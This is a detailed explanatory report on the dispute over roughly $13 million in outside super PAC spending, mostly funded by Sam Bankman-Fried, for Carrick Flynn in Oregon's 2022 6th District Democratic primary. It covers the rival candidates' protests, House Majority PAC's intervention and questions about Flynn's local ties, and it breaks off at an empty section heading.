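# The backlash against outside money for Carrick Flynn in Oregon's 6th District, 2022

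## The new district, the candidates and the first outside money (February to early April 2022)

In the spring of 2022 Carrick Flynn, a policy researcher who had never run for office, sought the Democratic nomination for the US House seat in Oregon's new 6th Congressional District. Three super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate, spent about $13 million to support him. Most of it came from Protect Our Future, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded. Rival candidates, one of Oregon's senators and the state's press objected to the spending, and on 17 May Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state representative, by about two to one. The dispute started in late February over a purchase of roughly half a million dollars in television advertising.

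### The seat and the field

Oregon gained its sixth House seat after the 2020 census. The district runs from Portland's south-western suburbs to Salem, the state capital, and includes all of Polk and Yamhill counties and parts of three others. About 21 percent of its residents are Hispanic, the largest share in the state, according to Grisales's report for National Public Radio, *Bitter feuds and crypto ties*. Joe Biden won the area within the new lines by 55 percent to 42 in 2020, according to The Hill's *Mystery candidate shakes up Oregon House contest*. Stites (2022) reported in *Oregon's new Congressional district draws a big field of candidates*, for Oregon Public Broadcasting, that Democrats had about 26,000 more registered voters there than Republicans. The Democratic nominee would therefore start as a modest favourite in November.

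Two rules of the primary made advertising more effective than usual. Only registered Democrats could vote, and the candidate with the most votes would win, with no runoff. In a field of nine, someone could win the nomination with well under half the vote, so a candidate who was unknown in February had a real chance if enough voters knew the name by May.

Seven of the nine drew regular coverage:

- Andrea Salinas, a state representative from Lake Oswego and former congressional aide and lobbyist, had led the state House committee on redistricting and had the backing of large unions and environmental groups.
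- Teresa Alonso Leon, a three-term state representative from Woodburn, came to Oregon from Mexico at the age of four, the daughter of farmworkers.
- Loretta Smith, a former Multnomah County commissioner, had worked for Senator Ron Wyden for 14 years.
- Kathleen Harder, a Salem physician, had chaired the Oregon Medical Board.
- Matt West, an engineer at Intel, was leading an attempt to unionise the company's engineers.
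- Cody Reynolds, an Army veteran and early Bitcoin investor who had already lost several races for Congress, was paying for most of this one himself.
- Carrick Flynn, 35, grew up in the Oregon logging town of Vernonia, had worked on artificial intelligence policy and then on pandemic prevention, and filed in February.

Flynn was an unusual candidate for Oregon. The Hill noted that all five of the state's sitting House members had first served in the legislature or on a county commission, and that the last Oregonian to go straight from private life to Congress had done so in 1998. When the field was forming, the political consultant Paige Richardson had described the seat, in Willamette Week's *A New Seat in Congress Attracts Some Familiar Faces* (2021), as an opening for another woman, a person of colour, or someone from the middle of the Willamette Valley. Salinas, Alonso Leon and Smith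 are all women of colour who have held elected office.

### What Protect Our Future was, and what it could legally do

In the 2020 cycle, a donor could give a candidate for Congress at most $2,800 per election. A super PAC can raise any amount from one person and spend it on independent expenditures, meaning advertising or other work for or against a candidate that the candidate has no part in. If the super PAC and the candidate cooperate, the spending counts as a contribution and the limit applies. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports and hears complaints, requires the super PAC to report each sizeable purchase within a day or two. The filer must declare, under penalty of perjury, that nobody made the expenditure in consultation with a candidate or at a candidate's suggestion. A 2024 FEC opinion now lets outside groups coordinate some canvassing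 with candidates, and the watchdog group CREW (2026) has sued to overturn it.

Protect Our Future was a hybrid PAC, which can act as a super PAC from one bank account and give directly to campaigns from another. FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022) found that by July it had made no direct gifts, so in practice it worked as a super PAC. It started in January 2022 with the stated aim of electing "champions for pandemic prevention". Its president, Michael Sadowsky, had been a strategist at Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that Bankman-Fried partly financed, and the PAC considered that group's endorsements when it chose candidates.

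Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX from the Bahamas and had an estimated fortune of $21 billion. He also supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most measurable good. Many in the movement hold to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future, for example from pandemics or advanced AI, is a key moral priority. The Hill described posts on an effective altruist forum in which users reasoned that a few million dollars spent on one race might lead to billions in federal spending on pandemic preparedness. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called a personal donation to Flynn "the best $5,800 I've ever donated". The forum users' estimate depended heavily on how far one new member out of 435 could move the federal budget, which nobody could know in advance.

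Voters could not yet check who was funding the PAC. When it announced $1 million for Jasmine Crockett, a state representative running for Congress in Dallas, The Texas Tribune (2022) wrote that the PAC did not have to disclose its donors yet and that Bankman-Fried was "reportedly" among them. Later filings showed that he had given $23 million of the $28 million the PAC had raised by the end of June.

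### The first purchase

On 18 February an agency acting for the PAC asked the cable operator Ziply Fiber to carry an advertisement that the company's public file, *Political Record of Request* (2022), describes only as "Pro Carrick Flynn". *Cryptocurrency Billionaire's Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big*, published soon afterwards in the Portland newspaper Willamette Week, reported more than $420,000 in television time for the last week of February and the first week of March. The PAC's own filing, dated 22 February, listed a higher television figure of $540,600, plus $815,976 for digital advertising, for a total of $1.37 million with production costs.

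That first article already contained most of the later argument. Robin Logsdon, West's campaign manager, told the paper that "a tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas has no place in Oregon politics" and accused Bankman-Fried of trying to buy a seat for a friend. Avital Balwit, Flynn's campaign manager, answered that Flynn had never met or talked to Bankman-Fried. The PAC did not return the paper's calls.

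Monahan then reported the full $1.37 million in *A Super PAC Continues to Spend Big on the New Congressional Seat* and went further in questioning the motive. The advertisements, under the line "Progress. Not Politics", presented Flynn as someone who had grown up poor and would protect Medicare and Social Security. Monahan suggested that this might be misdirection, and that Bankman-Fried cared more about how cryptocurrency was taxed and regulated. The evidence was thin, consisting of a Politico report that he was trying to influence regulation in Washington, with nothing to connect Flynn to the subject. Super PACs also routinely advertise on whatever they think will win votes, regardless of what their donors want. But the PAC had chosen not to explain itself to local reporters, so the most detailed account of its motives that Oregon readers had in those weeks came from people who distrusted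 it.

It's hard to say how much Willamette Week's coverage created the issue and how much it recorded what voters could see on television. The paper published running totals of the outside spending, along with rival campaigns' responses. In early May, Stites wrote that spending by political committees, rather than the issues facing voters, had dominated discussion of the race.

### West's complaint to the FEC

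Logsdon made the first formal charge within two weeks of the first purchase, in a letter dated 1 March that asked the FEC to investigate whether Flynn's campaign and Protect Our Future had coordinated. According to Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon's New Seat*, the PAC sent its advertisement to television stations on 17 February, the same day Flynn's campaign uploaded a video containing some of the same footage to its public YouTube channel. Logsdon argued that the campaign must have handed over the footage beforehand, because an agency could hardly find it, cut an advertisement from it and deliver the advertisement within hours.

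The Flynn campaign replied that the footage had been public for longer than that. It sent the paper a screenshot showing that it had posted a shorter, 58-second video on 4 February. That video was private when the story first ran, but the campaign then made it public again and supplied screenshots of YouTube's viewing statistics as evidence that it had been public in February. Willamette Week noted that the video had 116 views, about as many as the campaign's more recent public videos. Balwit called the complaint "frivolous". Sadowsky called the allegation "absurd and inaccurate" and said the PAC had made all its advertisements from publicly available content.

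I would be wrong to treat the two accounts as equal.

The campaign answered the specific claim with a dated record, and the newspaper added to its headline that Flynn's side had provided evidence to the contrary. There was still no explanation of why the shorter video had been private when reporters looked.

The date mattered because of how the FEC had treated similar cases. Many campaigns post silent footage of the candidate, known as b-roll, knowing that friendly groups will use it, and Flynn's website linked to his under "media resources". Under FEC rules, an advertisement counts as coordinated if it meets three conditions: someone other than the candidate paid for it; its content qualifies, as reused campaign material does; and the two sides dealt with each other in one of five ways, such as a request from the campaign, a substantial discussion or a shared vendor. A separate regulation,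 stricter on the spender, treats a group that republishes campaign material as having made a contribution even if nobody coordinated.

Six weeks after West's complaint, commissioners Dickerson and Trainor explained in *Statement of Reasons* how they read these rules. The statement dealt with complaints about three Senate candidates in the 2020 elections. One complaint involved Gary Peters's campaign in Michigan, which posted b-roll on 1 November 2019. The group VoteVets released an advertisement using it five days later. The FEC's staff lawyers recommended proceeding against the outside groups for republishing the material, but dropping the charges against the candidates. Dickerson and Trainor voted to dismiss the case against the groups as well. They thought the stricter regulation contradicted the statute, and held that posting footage for everyone is not a "request" to anyone in particular,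 however soon the advertisement follows.

If the 4 February video was public, Flynn's campaign faced little legal risk under either reading. The PAC faced more, because the staff lawyers thought that reusing even public footage could break the rules. If the footage was private until 17 February, the obvious explanation would have been that the campaign gave it to the PAC privately. Dickerson and Trainor said a finding of coordination required that kind of private contact.

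The outcome of West's complaint is unknown. Searches of the FEC's published case files turn up no decision on it. The agency did publish its 6–0 dismissal of a different complaint from the same primary, *MUR #7956*, about disclaimers on material from Reynolds's campaign.

### The total by 6 April

The complaint did not slow the spending. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* lists the PAC's purchases by date, and those for Flynn add up to the following totals.

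| Date in 2022 | Main purchases since the previous date | Running total for Flynn |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Television and digital advertising | $1.37 million |
| 15 March | More television, first radio | $1.93 million |
| 22 March | Television, a second large digital purchase, radio, first mailings | $3.60 million |
| 29 March | $895,200 of television, more radio and mail | $4.73 million |
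| 5 April | Mail and yard signs | $4.88 million |

Jaquiss reported a larger number in Willamette Week. *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* put Protect Our Future's spending at $5.8 million through 6 April, including $847,000 for door-knockers in a single entry on 5 April. The PAC's own expenditures include no such entry, and without it the two counts nearly agree. The canvassing money probably came from Justice Unites Us, a super PAC formed in March whose funding became clear only after the vote. So $5.8 million is a fair figure for total outside spending for Flynn by then, and about $4.9 million for Protect Our Future's share.

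Either figure was far more than the candidates had raised. Salinas, who had perhaps the most institutional support of the candidates, told Jaquiss that her campaign had taken in less than $600,000, about an eighth of what the PAC alone had spent on Flynn. Flynn's campaign reported $827,000, according to The Hill, which said this was more than the rest of the Democratic field combined. That comparison can't include Reynolds, who had put more than $2 million of his own money into the race.

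By 6 April the PAC had spent about $1.92 million on Lucy McBath, a sitting congresswoman in Georgia, and $0.99 million on Crockett, who had the endorsement of the retiring incumbent in Dallas. It had spent more on Flynn than on the two of them combined, about 63 percent of its total spending, although he had never held office and had no comparable local backing. This fits the PAC's stated purpose reasonably well, since Flynn was the one who had worked full time on pandemic policy, but it also fits his rivals' suspicion that a single donor had picked him out.

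Up to this point the rivals had complained about one billionaire. That changed within days, when Willamette Week's *Murmurs* (2022) reported that House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, was also backing Flynn, with $1 million.

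## House Majority PAC backs Flynn and his rivals protest (April 2022)

Rival campaigns learned from broadcasters' paperwork that House Majority PAC was backing Flynn. Salem Reporter's *House Democrats’ PAC buys ads for Carrick Flynn in CD6* reported that stations must publish requests for political airtime, and that on Monday 11 April the campaigns pointed to an advertisement due to start in Portland the next morning. *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite* (VanderHart, Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2022) reported that two filings for the station KPTV named Flynn and gave the subjects as "climate change" and "clean energy jobs", while one for KOIN mentioned only "various congressional districts". In a request to Ziply Fiber the same day, the PAC's buying agency described the advertisement as pro-Flynn and gave the election date as 17 May.

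Most reports put the purchase at about $1 million. Salon's *“Unprecedented”: Oregon Dems angry after Pelosi PAC and crypto-bro backed newcomer* (2022) treated part of that sum as general election spending, because the group had also booked time in late October and early November. The FEC reports suggest otherwise. ProPublica's *House Majority Pac Independent Expenditures* lists six purchases supporting Flynn between 12 and 19 April, totaling $939,477: two blocks of television at $448,800 each and $41,877 of production. The autumn airtime seems to have been part of a separate $102 million national plan the group had announced in March.

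House Majority PAC almost never supports a candidate in a Democratic primary. It exists to win general elections, mostly by attacking Republicans, and 94 percent of the $51.1 million it had spent by 19 October 2022 went toward opposing candidates. Daily Kos' *A major Democratic group is taking sides in a House primary* reports that it had supported Democrats in a primary only twice in its ten years, Julia Brownley in 2012 and Salud Carbajal in 2016. Both were running for open seats in California, where candidates of all parties share one primary ballot and the top two go on to November. If several Democrats split the vote there, two Republicans can take both places. Oregon had no such risk because its Democratic primary would always produce a Democratic nominee. The next Democrat the group supported before a primary was Rudy Salas, also in California, on whom it spent about $276,000 in May.

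The party's official House committee, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, told reporters it was staying out of the 6th District. It had already annoyed Democrats in the neighboring 5th by campaigning for the incumbent, Kurt Schrader. Four county parties had responded by endorsing his challenger.

### The six rivals' complaint

Salinas, Alonso Leon, Smith, Harder, West and Reynolds put out a joint statement that Monday. The other two candidates, Ricky Barajas and Greg Goodwin, took no position. Monahan, in *Candidates for Oregon’s New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing*, recalled that Willamette Week had asked five candidates the week before whom they would vote for if they couldn't vote for themselves. None chose Flynn, and they stayed silent when reminded of his name.

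On Tuesday 12 April five of the six took turns reading a statement at the Marion County Democrats' office in Salem. The sixth, Alonso Leon, supported the statement but had a scheduling conflict. The candidates called the purchase "a slap in the face" to the state's Democratic voters and volunteers. Afterwards they spoke to reporters only individually, according to East Oregonian's *Democratic rivals say Oregon’s new congressional district is not for sale* (2022).

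They objected mainly that party leaders should not choose the nominee in an open primary. In the statement they asked House Majority PAC to "let the voters of Oregon decide". Senator Jeff Merkley made the same point on Twitter on the day of the press conference. He wrote that he had not endorsed anyone, but that it was "flat-out wrong" for the group to weigh in when several strong candidates were running. His criticism was harder to dismiss than the candidates' own because he was not backing a candidate. Salinas also objected to the procedure, telling Axios that the chance to seek the group's support "was not something made widely available" (*Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary*).

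House Majority PAC never argued that it was backing Flynn to keep a weak candidate from winning the nomination. A party could reasonably step in for that reason, since without a runoff a weak candidate can win a crowded primary. East Oregonian gave the example of Wes Cooley, who won a Republican nomination in 1994 with 23 percent of the vote in a field of seven, then left office after one term, having been accused of misstating his military record. But it would have been an odd argument to make for Flynn, who had no record in office to examine.

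The rivals also argued that Democrats would need the money in November. The party had a very thin House majority and expected to struggle to keep it, and Salinas told Axios that the group should be defending the seats Democrats already held. The strength of this argument depends partly on how safe the 6th District was. *‘A slap in the face’: House Dems’ super PAC sparks Latino backlash* (Rodriguez, 2022), in Politico, said that Republicans had not even targeted it, but Salem Reporter wrote that the National Republican Congressional Committee had added the district to its target list in March. House Majority PAC's later spending suggests that the Republican interest was real. On 1 November it reported a single television purchase of $949,722 there against the Republican nominee, Mike Erickson, slightly more than the $939,477 it had spent on Flynn in the whole primary. Still, the spending on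 Flynn was less than 1 percent of the group's announced autumn budget, so it alone was unlikely to cost Democrats the House.

### Passing over women of colour

The angriest criticism was about the candidates the group had passed over. Four of the six signers were women, and three of them were women of colour who had held elected office, including Salinas, the state House majority whip in 2021. Flynn, a white man, had never held elected office.

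Smith made the harshest criticism, saying that Pelosi "has put her foot on the neck of Black women in Oregon". East Oregonian took this as a comparison with a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd in 2020. Smith argued that Black women had given Pelosi her majority and helped elect Biden, and that Pelosi's allies were now spending against a candidate who would be the first Black person to represent Oregon in Congress. In a written statement, Alonso Leon called the decision an attack on everyone "who wants our government to reflect the country".

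Associated Press' *'Wrong': Dem candidates blast PAC influence in new district* (2022) reported that Pelosi's role, if any, in House Majority PAC's support for Flynn was unknown, but noted that her top political fundraiser, Mike Smith, had become the PAC's senior adviser the year before. Her campaign office referred Axios back to the PAC for comment.

The comparison of experience was accurate, and House Majority PAC never disputed it. But the critics could not establish why the PAC had preferred Flynn. Without an explanation from the PAC, they had little to go on except its choice, and they inferred disregard from that.

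### BOLD PAC's case

BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, protested on the same day as the six rivals. It had already recruited Salinas, choosing her over Alonso Leon, and helped her hire staff and consultants, according to The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon* (2022).

CHC BOLD PAC (2022) released a statement on 11 April from its chairman, Representative Ruben Gallego of Arizona. He wrote that voters and candidates of colour had delivered the Democratic majorities of 2020, with Latinas prominent in turning out the vote, and that the party would depend on them again in the midterms. Yet the party's largest House spender, he said, had "deliberately chosen not to endorse" one of the best-qualified Latinas running anywhere, in a state that had never elected a Latino to Congress. Representative Sylvia Garcia of Texas, a BOLD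 PAC board member whom The Hill described as a close Pelosi ally, warned that those who take Latino voters for granted "do so at their own peril".

The dispute reflected a worry that Republicans were gaining among Latino voters and that Democrats were doing too little about it. Gallego cited House Majority PAC's advertising budget as evidence. By Rodriguez's count, the group had reserved about $1.3 million for Spanish-language advertising out of more than $101 million, all of it in California and Texas. In The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus throws $1 million into disputed Oregon primary*, Gallego said such a small share called into question the group's "ability to win races". The share is low, but it is a narrow measure of outreach to Latino voters, many of whom watch television in English. Axios noted that the group had spent $19 million on Hispanic candidates in six competitive races in 2018.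 Abby Curran Horrell, the PAC's executive director, treated Oregon as an exception and told The Hill that the two organisations agreed in "the vast majority of races".

BOLD PAC also had some leverage. It usually gave House Majority PAC between $1.25 million and $3 million per election cycle after the primaries, according to The Hill's *Democrats rebel against leadership super PAC in expensive Oregon primary*. Gallego now said that many of BOLD PAC's members were "questioning the relationship". The breach did not last, and in the autumn Horrell said the two groups were working "hand in hand", in a comment for CHC BOLD PAC's *Hispanic Caucus spends big on its candidates*.

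The critics shared a concern about representation but did not unite behind one candidate. The Skanner (2022) reported that the Congressional Black Caucus's PAC endorsed Smith on 11 May. A strategist with a Latino group that was considering Alonso Leon told HuffPost that Salinas's earlier work as a lobbyist had put the group off. State records linked Salinas to a pharmacy benefit manager and a coal plant owner, though her campaign said her firm had mistakenly listed her with those clients.

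### A super PAC for Salinas

On 25 April CHC BOLD PAC (2022) announced $1 million of television and digital advertising for Salinas, to run from the next day until the primary. Gallego had no say in the purchase because he headed the side of the organisation that works directly with candidates. A separate side, barred from contact with campaigns, handles independent expenditures. BOLD PAC eventually spent $1.4 million, the most it had ever spent independently on one candidate. The Hill reported that BOLD PAC decided to spend only after House Majority PAC had backed Flynn.

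Two weeks after Salinas protested about Washington money, it was paying for her advertisements too, which weakens part of the complaint. West had told reporters that "D.C. elites and billionaires" should not be buying elections, and BOLD PAC belongs to members of Congress, nearly all of them from other states. If the principle was that only Oregonians should influence the choice, her side broke it as well. BOLD PAC's executive director said afterwards that the group had been "very closely involved in guiding the strategic ship" of her campaign. Nobody had shown that Protect Our Future had a similar relationship with Flynn's campaign. BOLD PAC's internal wall made the arrangement lawful, but it might not have done much to reassure a voter who disliked super PACs.

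The evidence from April suggests, though, that the six united because party leaders had taken sides. Protect Our Future had already been on the air for seven weeks. The other campaigns had resented this, mostly quietly, and had taken no formal action apart from West's complaint to the FEC. But they issued a joint statement within hours of House Majority PAC's purchase becoming public. Salinas told The Hill that trouble had been building for some time and "this tipped all of us over".

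The two groups also have different purposes. BOLD PAC says it exists to elect Latinos, so nobody expects it to be neutral when a Latina is running. House Majority PAC raises money from every part of the party, including BOLD PAC, on the understanding that it will use the money against Republicans. A Democrat can object to House Majority PAC taking sides in a primary without objecting to super PACs in general. Merkley made this kind of objection, and BOLD PAC's advertising did not weaken it.

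Outside groups also spent much less for Salinas, about $1.6 million over the whole primary compared with more than $13 million for Flynn. The other five signers had no comparable help, so it would be unfair to call them inconsistent because of the support she received.

### What House Majority PAC and Flynn's campaign answered

House Majority PAC did not reply to Oregon Public Broadcasting on the first day. Its communications director, C.J. Warnke, later gave much the same statement to everyone who asked. He wrote that the group would do "whatever it takes to secure a Democratic House majority" and that supporting Flynn was a step towards that. He called Flynn "a strong, forward-looking son of Oregon". He didn't address the rivals' complaints or say why Flynn had a better chance than Salinas or Harder.

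Balwit, Flynn's campaign manager, told VanderHart that the outside advertisements were "always a surprise for us" and took this one as a sign of confidence in Flynn. She was more explicit than the PAC about his chances, calling him "the only candidate who can solidly carry this district" in the autumn. Her reasons, she told Salon, were that his focus on well-paid jobs, small and rural communities, and pandemic preparedness suited the district. Flynn told The Hill later in April that he was as surprised as anyone by the outside support.

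Little public evidence supported Balwit's claim. Rodriguez found no public polling on the race. Daily Kos objected that several of the candidates looked capable of winning the Democratic-leaning district.

The electability argument may still have been sincere. The Hill's anonymous sources in Oregon, one of whom said the party had asked him to run, said the official House committee had been recruiting candidates since 2021 because it feared losing the Willamette Valley seat. They also said national Democrats had signalled a preference for Flynn or Harder. The committee denied being involved. If the sources were right, some people in Washington had electoral reasons for liking Flynn. A simpler possibility is that House Majority PAC expected him to win, though a candidate already likely to win had little need for another $939,477. Two long-time Oregon insiders told Rodriguez that the PAC's support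 did not completely surprise them, given the amount of mail and advertising they had seen for Flynn.

### The suspicion of a trade

The group would not explain its support for Flynn, and its critics suggested that Bankman-Fried's money was the reason, though all of them hedged and none claimed to have seen evidence. In the joint statement, the six asked where the money for the advertisements was coming from and "what does its source want in exchange?" Logsdon, West's campaign manager, told VanderHart that he didn't know what the two sides had exchanged but could speculate "that promises have been made". Salinas told HuffPost that Bankman-Fried wanted to influence cryptocurrency policy in Washington and that "one could make a connection there". Smith accused House leaders of "apparently trading favors" and using the region as "a bargaining chip".

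Salinas seemed to hint that Bankman-Fried was paying for the House Majority PAC advertisements. On its own, that makes little sense because, as Daily Kos observed, he was already funding Flynn through his own super PAC, Protect Our Future, and could spend as much as he liked there. More plausibly, House Majority PAC spent its own money as a favour to him, hoping for a larger donation for November. Its support gave Flynn the party's backing, which Protect Our Future's advertising could not. House Majority PAC was also behind its Republican counterpart in fundraising, and Bankman-Fried was an obvious donor to court because he had given $5.2 million towards Biden's election in 2020. This would explain, as Warnke's statement did not, why the group dropped a ten-year habit for a newcomer.

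The suspected trade between the two super PACs was still a guess based on circumstantial evidence. David Shor, a Democratic pollster who had once employed Protect Our Future's president, told HuffPost that the people behind it "really were genuinely obsessed with preventing pandemics". Shor was not neutral, since he was backing Flynn. Even if he was right, a donor who badly wanted a pandemic specialist in Congress would have had more reason to offer a trade. Nobody produced evidence that Flynn knew of any bargain. The coordination rules concern dealings between a campaign and an outside group, so an understanding between two super PACs would not in itself have broken them.

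In April nobody outside the two organisations could confirm or rule out such a deal. VanderHart (2022) wrote on 25 April, in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?*, that no federal filing had revealed one. That was weak evidence against a deal, because House Majority PAC reported its donors monthly and the latest report then due covered only March. Its report on April donors was due on 20 May, three days after the primary. VanderHart could not reach Bankman-Fried, and his brother Gabe would not comment on why the super PAC had spent so much on Flynn.

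## Questions about Flynn's ties to Oregon and to cryptocurrency (March to May 2022)

As Flynn's backers bought more advertising, more people asked who he was. Some doubted that he knew the district well enough to represent it, and others suspected that he would feel obliged to vote as Bankman-Fried wanted on cryptocurrency.

### Twelve years away

Nobody disputed that Flynn came from Oregon. He grew up in Vernonia, north-west of Portland and outside the new district, and his family lost its home there in a flood in 1996. He told The Hill that they were already relying on food banks before the flood. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship, and Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn* dates his degree there to 2008 and his Yale law degree to 2011. He then worked for nonprofit groups in India, Liberia, Kenya and elsewhere, studied AI policy at Oxford, and later worked at Georgetown University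 in Washington. He moved back to Oregon in 2020, when the pandemic hit, and rented a home in McMinnville, inside the district.

His voting record made the absence look worse. On 12 April, Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) reported that he had registered in Oregon at 18 and stayed registered, but had voted in only two of the 30 elections since 2008, the earliest year in his file. Those were the general elections of 2008 and 2016. The count is slightly unfair to him because it includes special elections that many regular voters skip, but he had also missed two of the four presidential elections and every midterm.

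Balwit answered for the campaign that Flynn had spent many years abroad and had voted a few weeks earlier in a Yamhill County recall. Distance is a weaker excuse for not voting in Oregon than in most states. Jeanne Atkins, a Democratic former secretary of state who later donated to Salinas, told the paper that Oregon routinely mails ballots to its voters living elsewhere. Living abroad also doesn't explain why Flynn didn't vote in November 2020, since he seems to have been back by then. He gave a simpler explanation, "I'm not political," on a podcast quoted by the conservative commentary site Oregon Catalyst in *Will candidate Carrick Flynn's $8M do the trick?*

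None of this affected whether Flynn could run. A candidate for the US House only has to live in the state at the time of the election. But Oregon requires candidates for governor to have lived there for three years, which kept Nicholas Kristof, the former *New York Times* columnist, out of that year's primary.

On residence alone, Flynn had a better claim to the seat than the front-runner, Salinas. Her home was outside the new district lines, according to Willamette Week's *The 6th District Food Chain* (2022), and Smith had entered the race before the lines existed, promising to buy a house in the district later. Paul Evans, a fellow Democratic legislator, thought it dishonourable of Salinas to run for a seat after leading the redistricting committee. She replied that she hadn't drawn the lines herself and credited the Senate president, Peter Courtney, with drawing them. But she already represented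 part of the new district, so some of its voters could judge her, unlike Flynn, by what she had done for them.

### Donors, doorsteps and the spotted owl

Few of Flynn's donors were from Oregon either. Monahan (2022), in *Piecing Through Carrick Flynn's Few Oregon Contributions*, counted ten named Oregonians who had given $20,220 between them, or 2.4 percent of the $830,000 his campaign had raised. One of the ten worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity central to the movement. Balwit said that dozens more Oregonians had given amounts too small for the campaign to list by name. This is plausible, but campaigns need not name donors who give $200 or less, so even a hundred more Oregonians giving $200 each would have raised the state's share only to about 5 percent.

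Rivals also complained that they never saw Flynn. At the April press conference Harder called him a "phantom candidate", and Reynolds said he didn't show up to events in person, Salon reported. In one of Protect Our Future's advertisements, Frank Bubenik, the mayor of Tualatin, praised Flynn for "looking out for all of us". Bubenik then told The Oregonian that he and Flynn had had "terrific chats" but had never met in person, according to VanderHart. The super PAC made that advertisement, not Flynn's campaign, so the choice of Bubenik is weak evidence of how Flynn spent his time. Flynn gave better evidence himself in Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn Says He's No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022), an interview on 1 May, when he said he had probably knocked on fewer than 500 doors after about three months of running.

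Willamette Week reporters called more than a dozen local officials and other influential people for *Six Residents of His District Give Their Impressions of Carrick Flynn* (2022). Few had met Flynn. Chuck Bennett, the mayor of Salem, had learned of him from television and still didn't know who he was. Ramsey McPhillips, a Yamhill County farmer, said that several candidates had visited his farm but Flynn had not, and that people there called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds".

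A first-time candidate would normally have to court these people, and Flynn's advertising let him bypass them, so some of their irritation was predictable. They were also wrong about some things. Bennett said in the paper's cover story, *How Oregon's New Congressional District Could Become a Colony* (2022), that as far as he knew Flynn had never been to Salem, but the same paper had run two photographs of Flynn in Salem in April. Those who had dealt with Flynn were kinder. Byron Brown, who taught him in Vernonia, remembered a quiet boy who thought before he spoke. Casey Kulla, a Yamhill County commissioner, took him on a drive through the forest to talk about land policy and found him "very awkward" but "very real". Kulla told The Hill he would help Flynn if he won the nomination, though he was "a little weirded out" by the money.

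Flynn's one prominent comment on a local issue drew a joint rebuke from several of the state's environmental groups. On a podcast, he had appeared to play down the need to protect the northern spotted owl, whose protection had sharply reduced logging in towns like his, and to sympathise with Timber Unity, a group that opposes carbon regulation. The National Wildlife Federation Action Fund had prepared about $200,000 of advertising for him, according to a rival campaign's count of FEC filings, but pulled back within days. His spokesman, Christian Sinderman, told Grisales that Flynn had misspoken. But Flynn told Willamette Week that he had not said what people claimed, was "emphatically not" a Timber Unity supporter, and worried about the economic damage to timber towns.

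The remark did appeal to Brian Clem, a former Democratic legislator from Salem who also grew up in a rural town. He said it made him consider voting for Flynn for the first time, because it proved Flynn was "an actual Oregonian who lived through this stuff". The remark drew more directly on Flynn's upbringing in Vernonia than anything else he said that spring, but his campaign explained it away.

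### What the newspapers concluded

Willamette Week endorsed Salinas on 27 April. *WW's May 2022 Endorsements* (2022) cited her work as a lobbyist for environmental, abortion-rights and labour groups, her decade as a congressional aide, and her effectiveness as a legislator since 2017. The editors called Flynn "a cipher", wrote that it was hard to find anyone in Oregon who knew him, and objected on principle to outside groups buying seats. His campaign attributed his absence from their interview to a coronavirus exposure, but he also declined a video call.

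The cover story a week later compared the district to a colony of a "distant crypto prince". By then Flynn had agreed to a 25-minute phone interview, in which he told the paper "you guys have missed me entirely". He said he had lived in Liberia, had malaria for a month and got by on $8,000 in 2015, while his Yale classmates were earning over a million. This is decent evidence that money and status did not drive him, but it did not address the editors' complaint, because none of it happened in Oregon.

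In October, The Oregonian, the state's largest newspaper, endorsed Salinas for the general election. Its editorial board praised her "effectiveness in passing legislation", according to a press release from the DCCC (2022), the Democrats' House campaign committee. Her opponent was a Republican, so the endorsement was not a judgement on Flynn.

### The suspicion about cryptocurrency

People suspected Bankman-Fried of buying a vote because he had business before Congress. Salon, citing Politico, reported that FTX had circulated a "regulatory wish list" that would let trading platforms choose their own regulator. He had also given money to Republican senators, and he was due to testify on cryptocurrency rules before the House Agriculture Committee five days before the primary. Oregon Catalyst made the charge most bluntly in *Meet Oregon's Crypto candidate (Congress #6)*, guessing that the "Our"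 in Protect Our Future meant the crypto industry.

Flynn denied any interest in cryptocurrency, telling the Salem *Statesman Journal* that he had "no background in crypto". He told The Hill that he had not studied it, had no policy recommendations, and was "just not a crypto person". No reporter found a statement, job or investment that contradicted him. His denial does not fully resolve the concern, though, because a new member of Congress with no views on a technical subject might be easier for a generous supporter to persuade, and he would know who had paid for his first campaign.

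A better reason to doubt the charge is that two of the candidates already had a stake in cryptocurrency, and Bankman-Fried backed neither. Reynolds said his fortune came from it. West held between $1 million and $5 million in cryptocurrency, according to his disclosure forms, and had worked on Yearn, a project that provides financial services through software, without a bank or broker. He had been running on a pro-crypto platform since the previous autumn, according to CoinDesk's *DeFi on the Ballot* (2021). A donor who only wanted a friendly vote could have backed West. The evidence is imperfect, because West was also a member of the Democratic Socialists of America, and a company like FTX might not want the same rules as the people building alternatives to it.

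Reynolds and West's own wealth also complicated the protest. Reynolds told Grisales that a Flynn victory would mean "democracy is dead", and in the same interview put his own spending on the race at $2.7 million. West had put in $400,000, pledged to spend whatever it took to get through the primary, and was selling digital collectibles called "Crypto Beavers" to raise more, according to CoinDesk's *Oregon Democrat Pitches Campaign NFTs in Crowded House Primary* (2022). Flynn replied that people who can pay for their own campaigns "cut off access to those of us who absolutely could not".

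He had a point about fairness between candidates. But people worried about what Flynn might owe his backers, and a candidate who spends his own fortune owes nobody for it. Reynolds and West together had also put in only about $3.1 million, less than a third of what Protect Our Future spent on Flynn.

### The pandemic explanation

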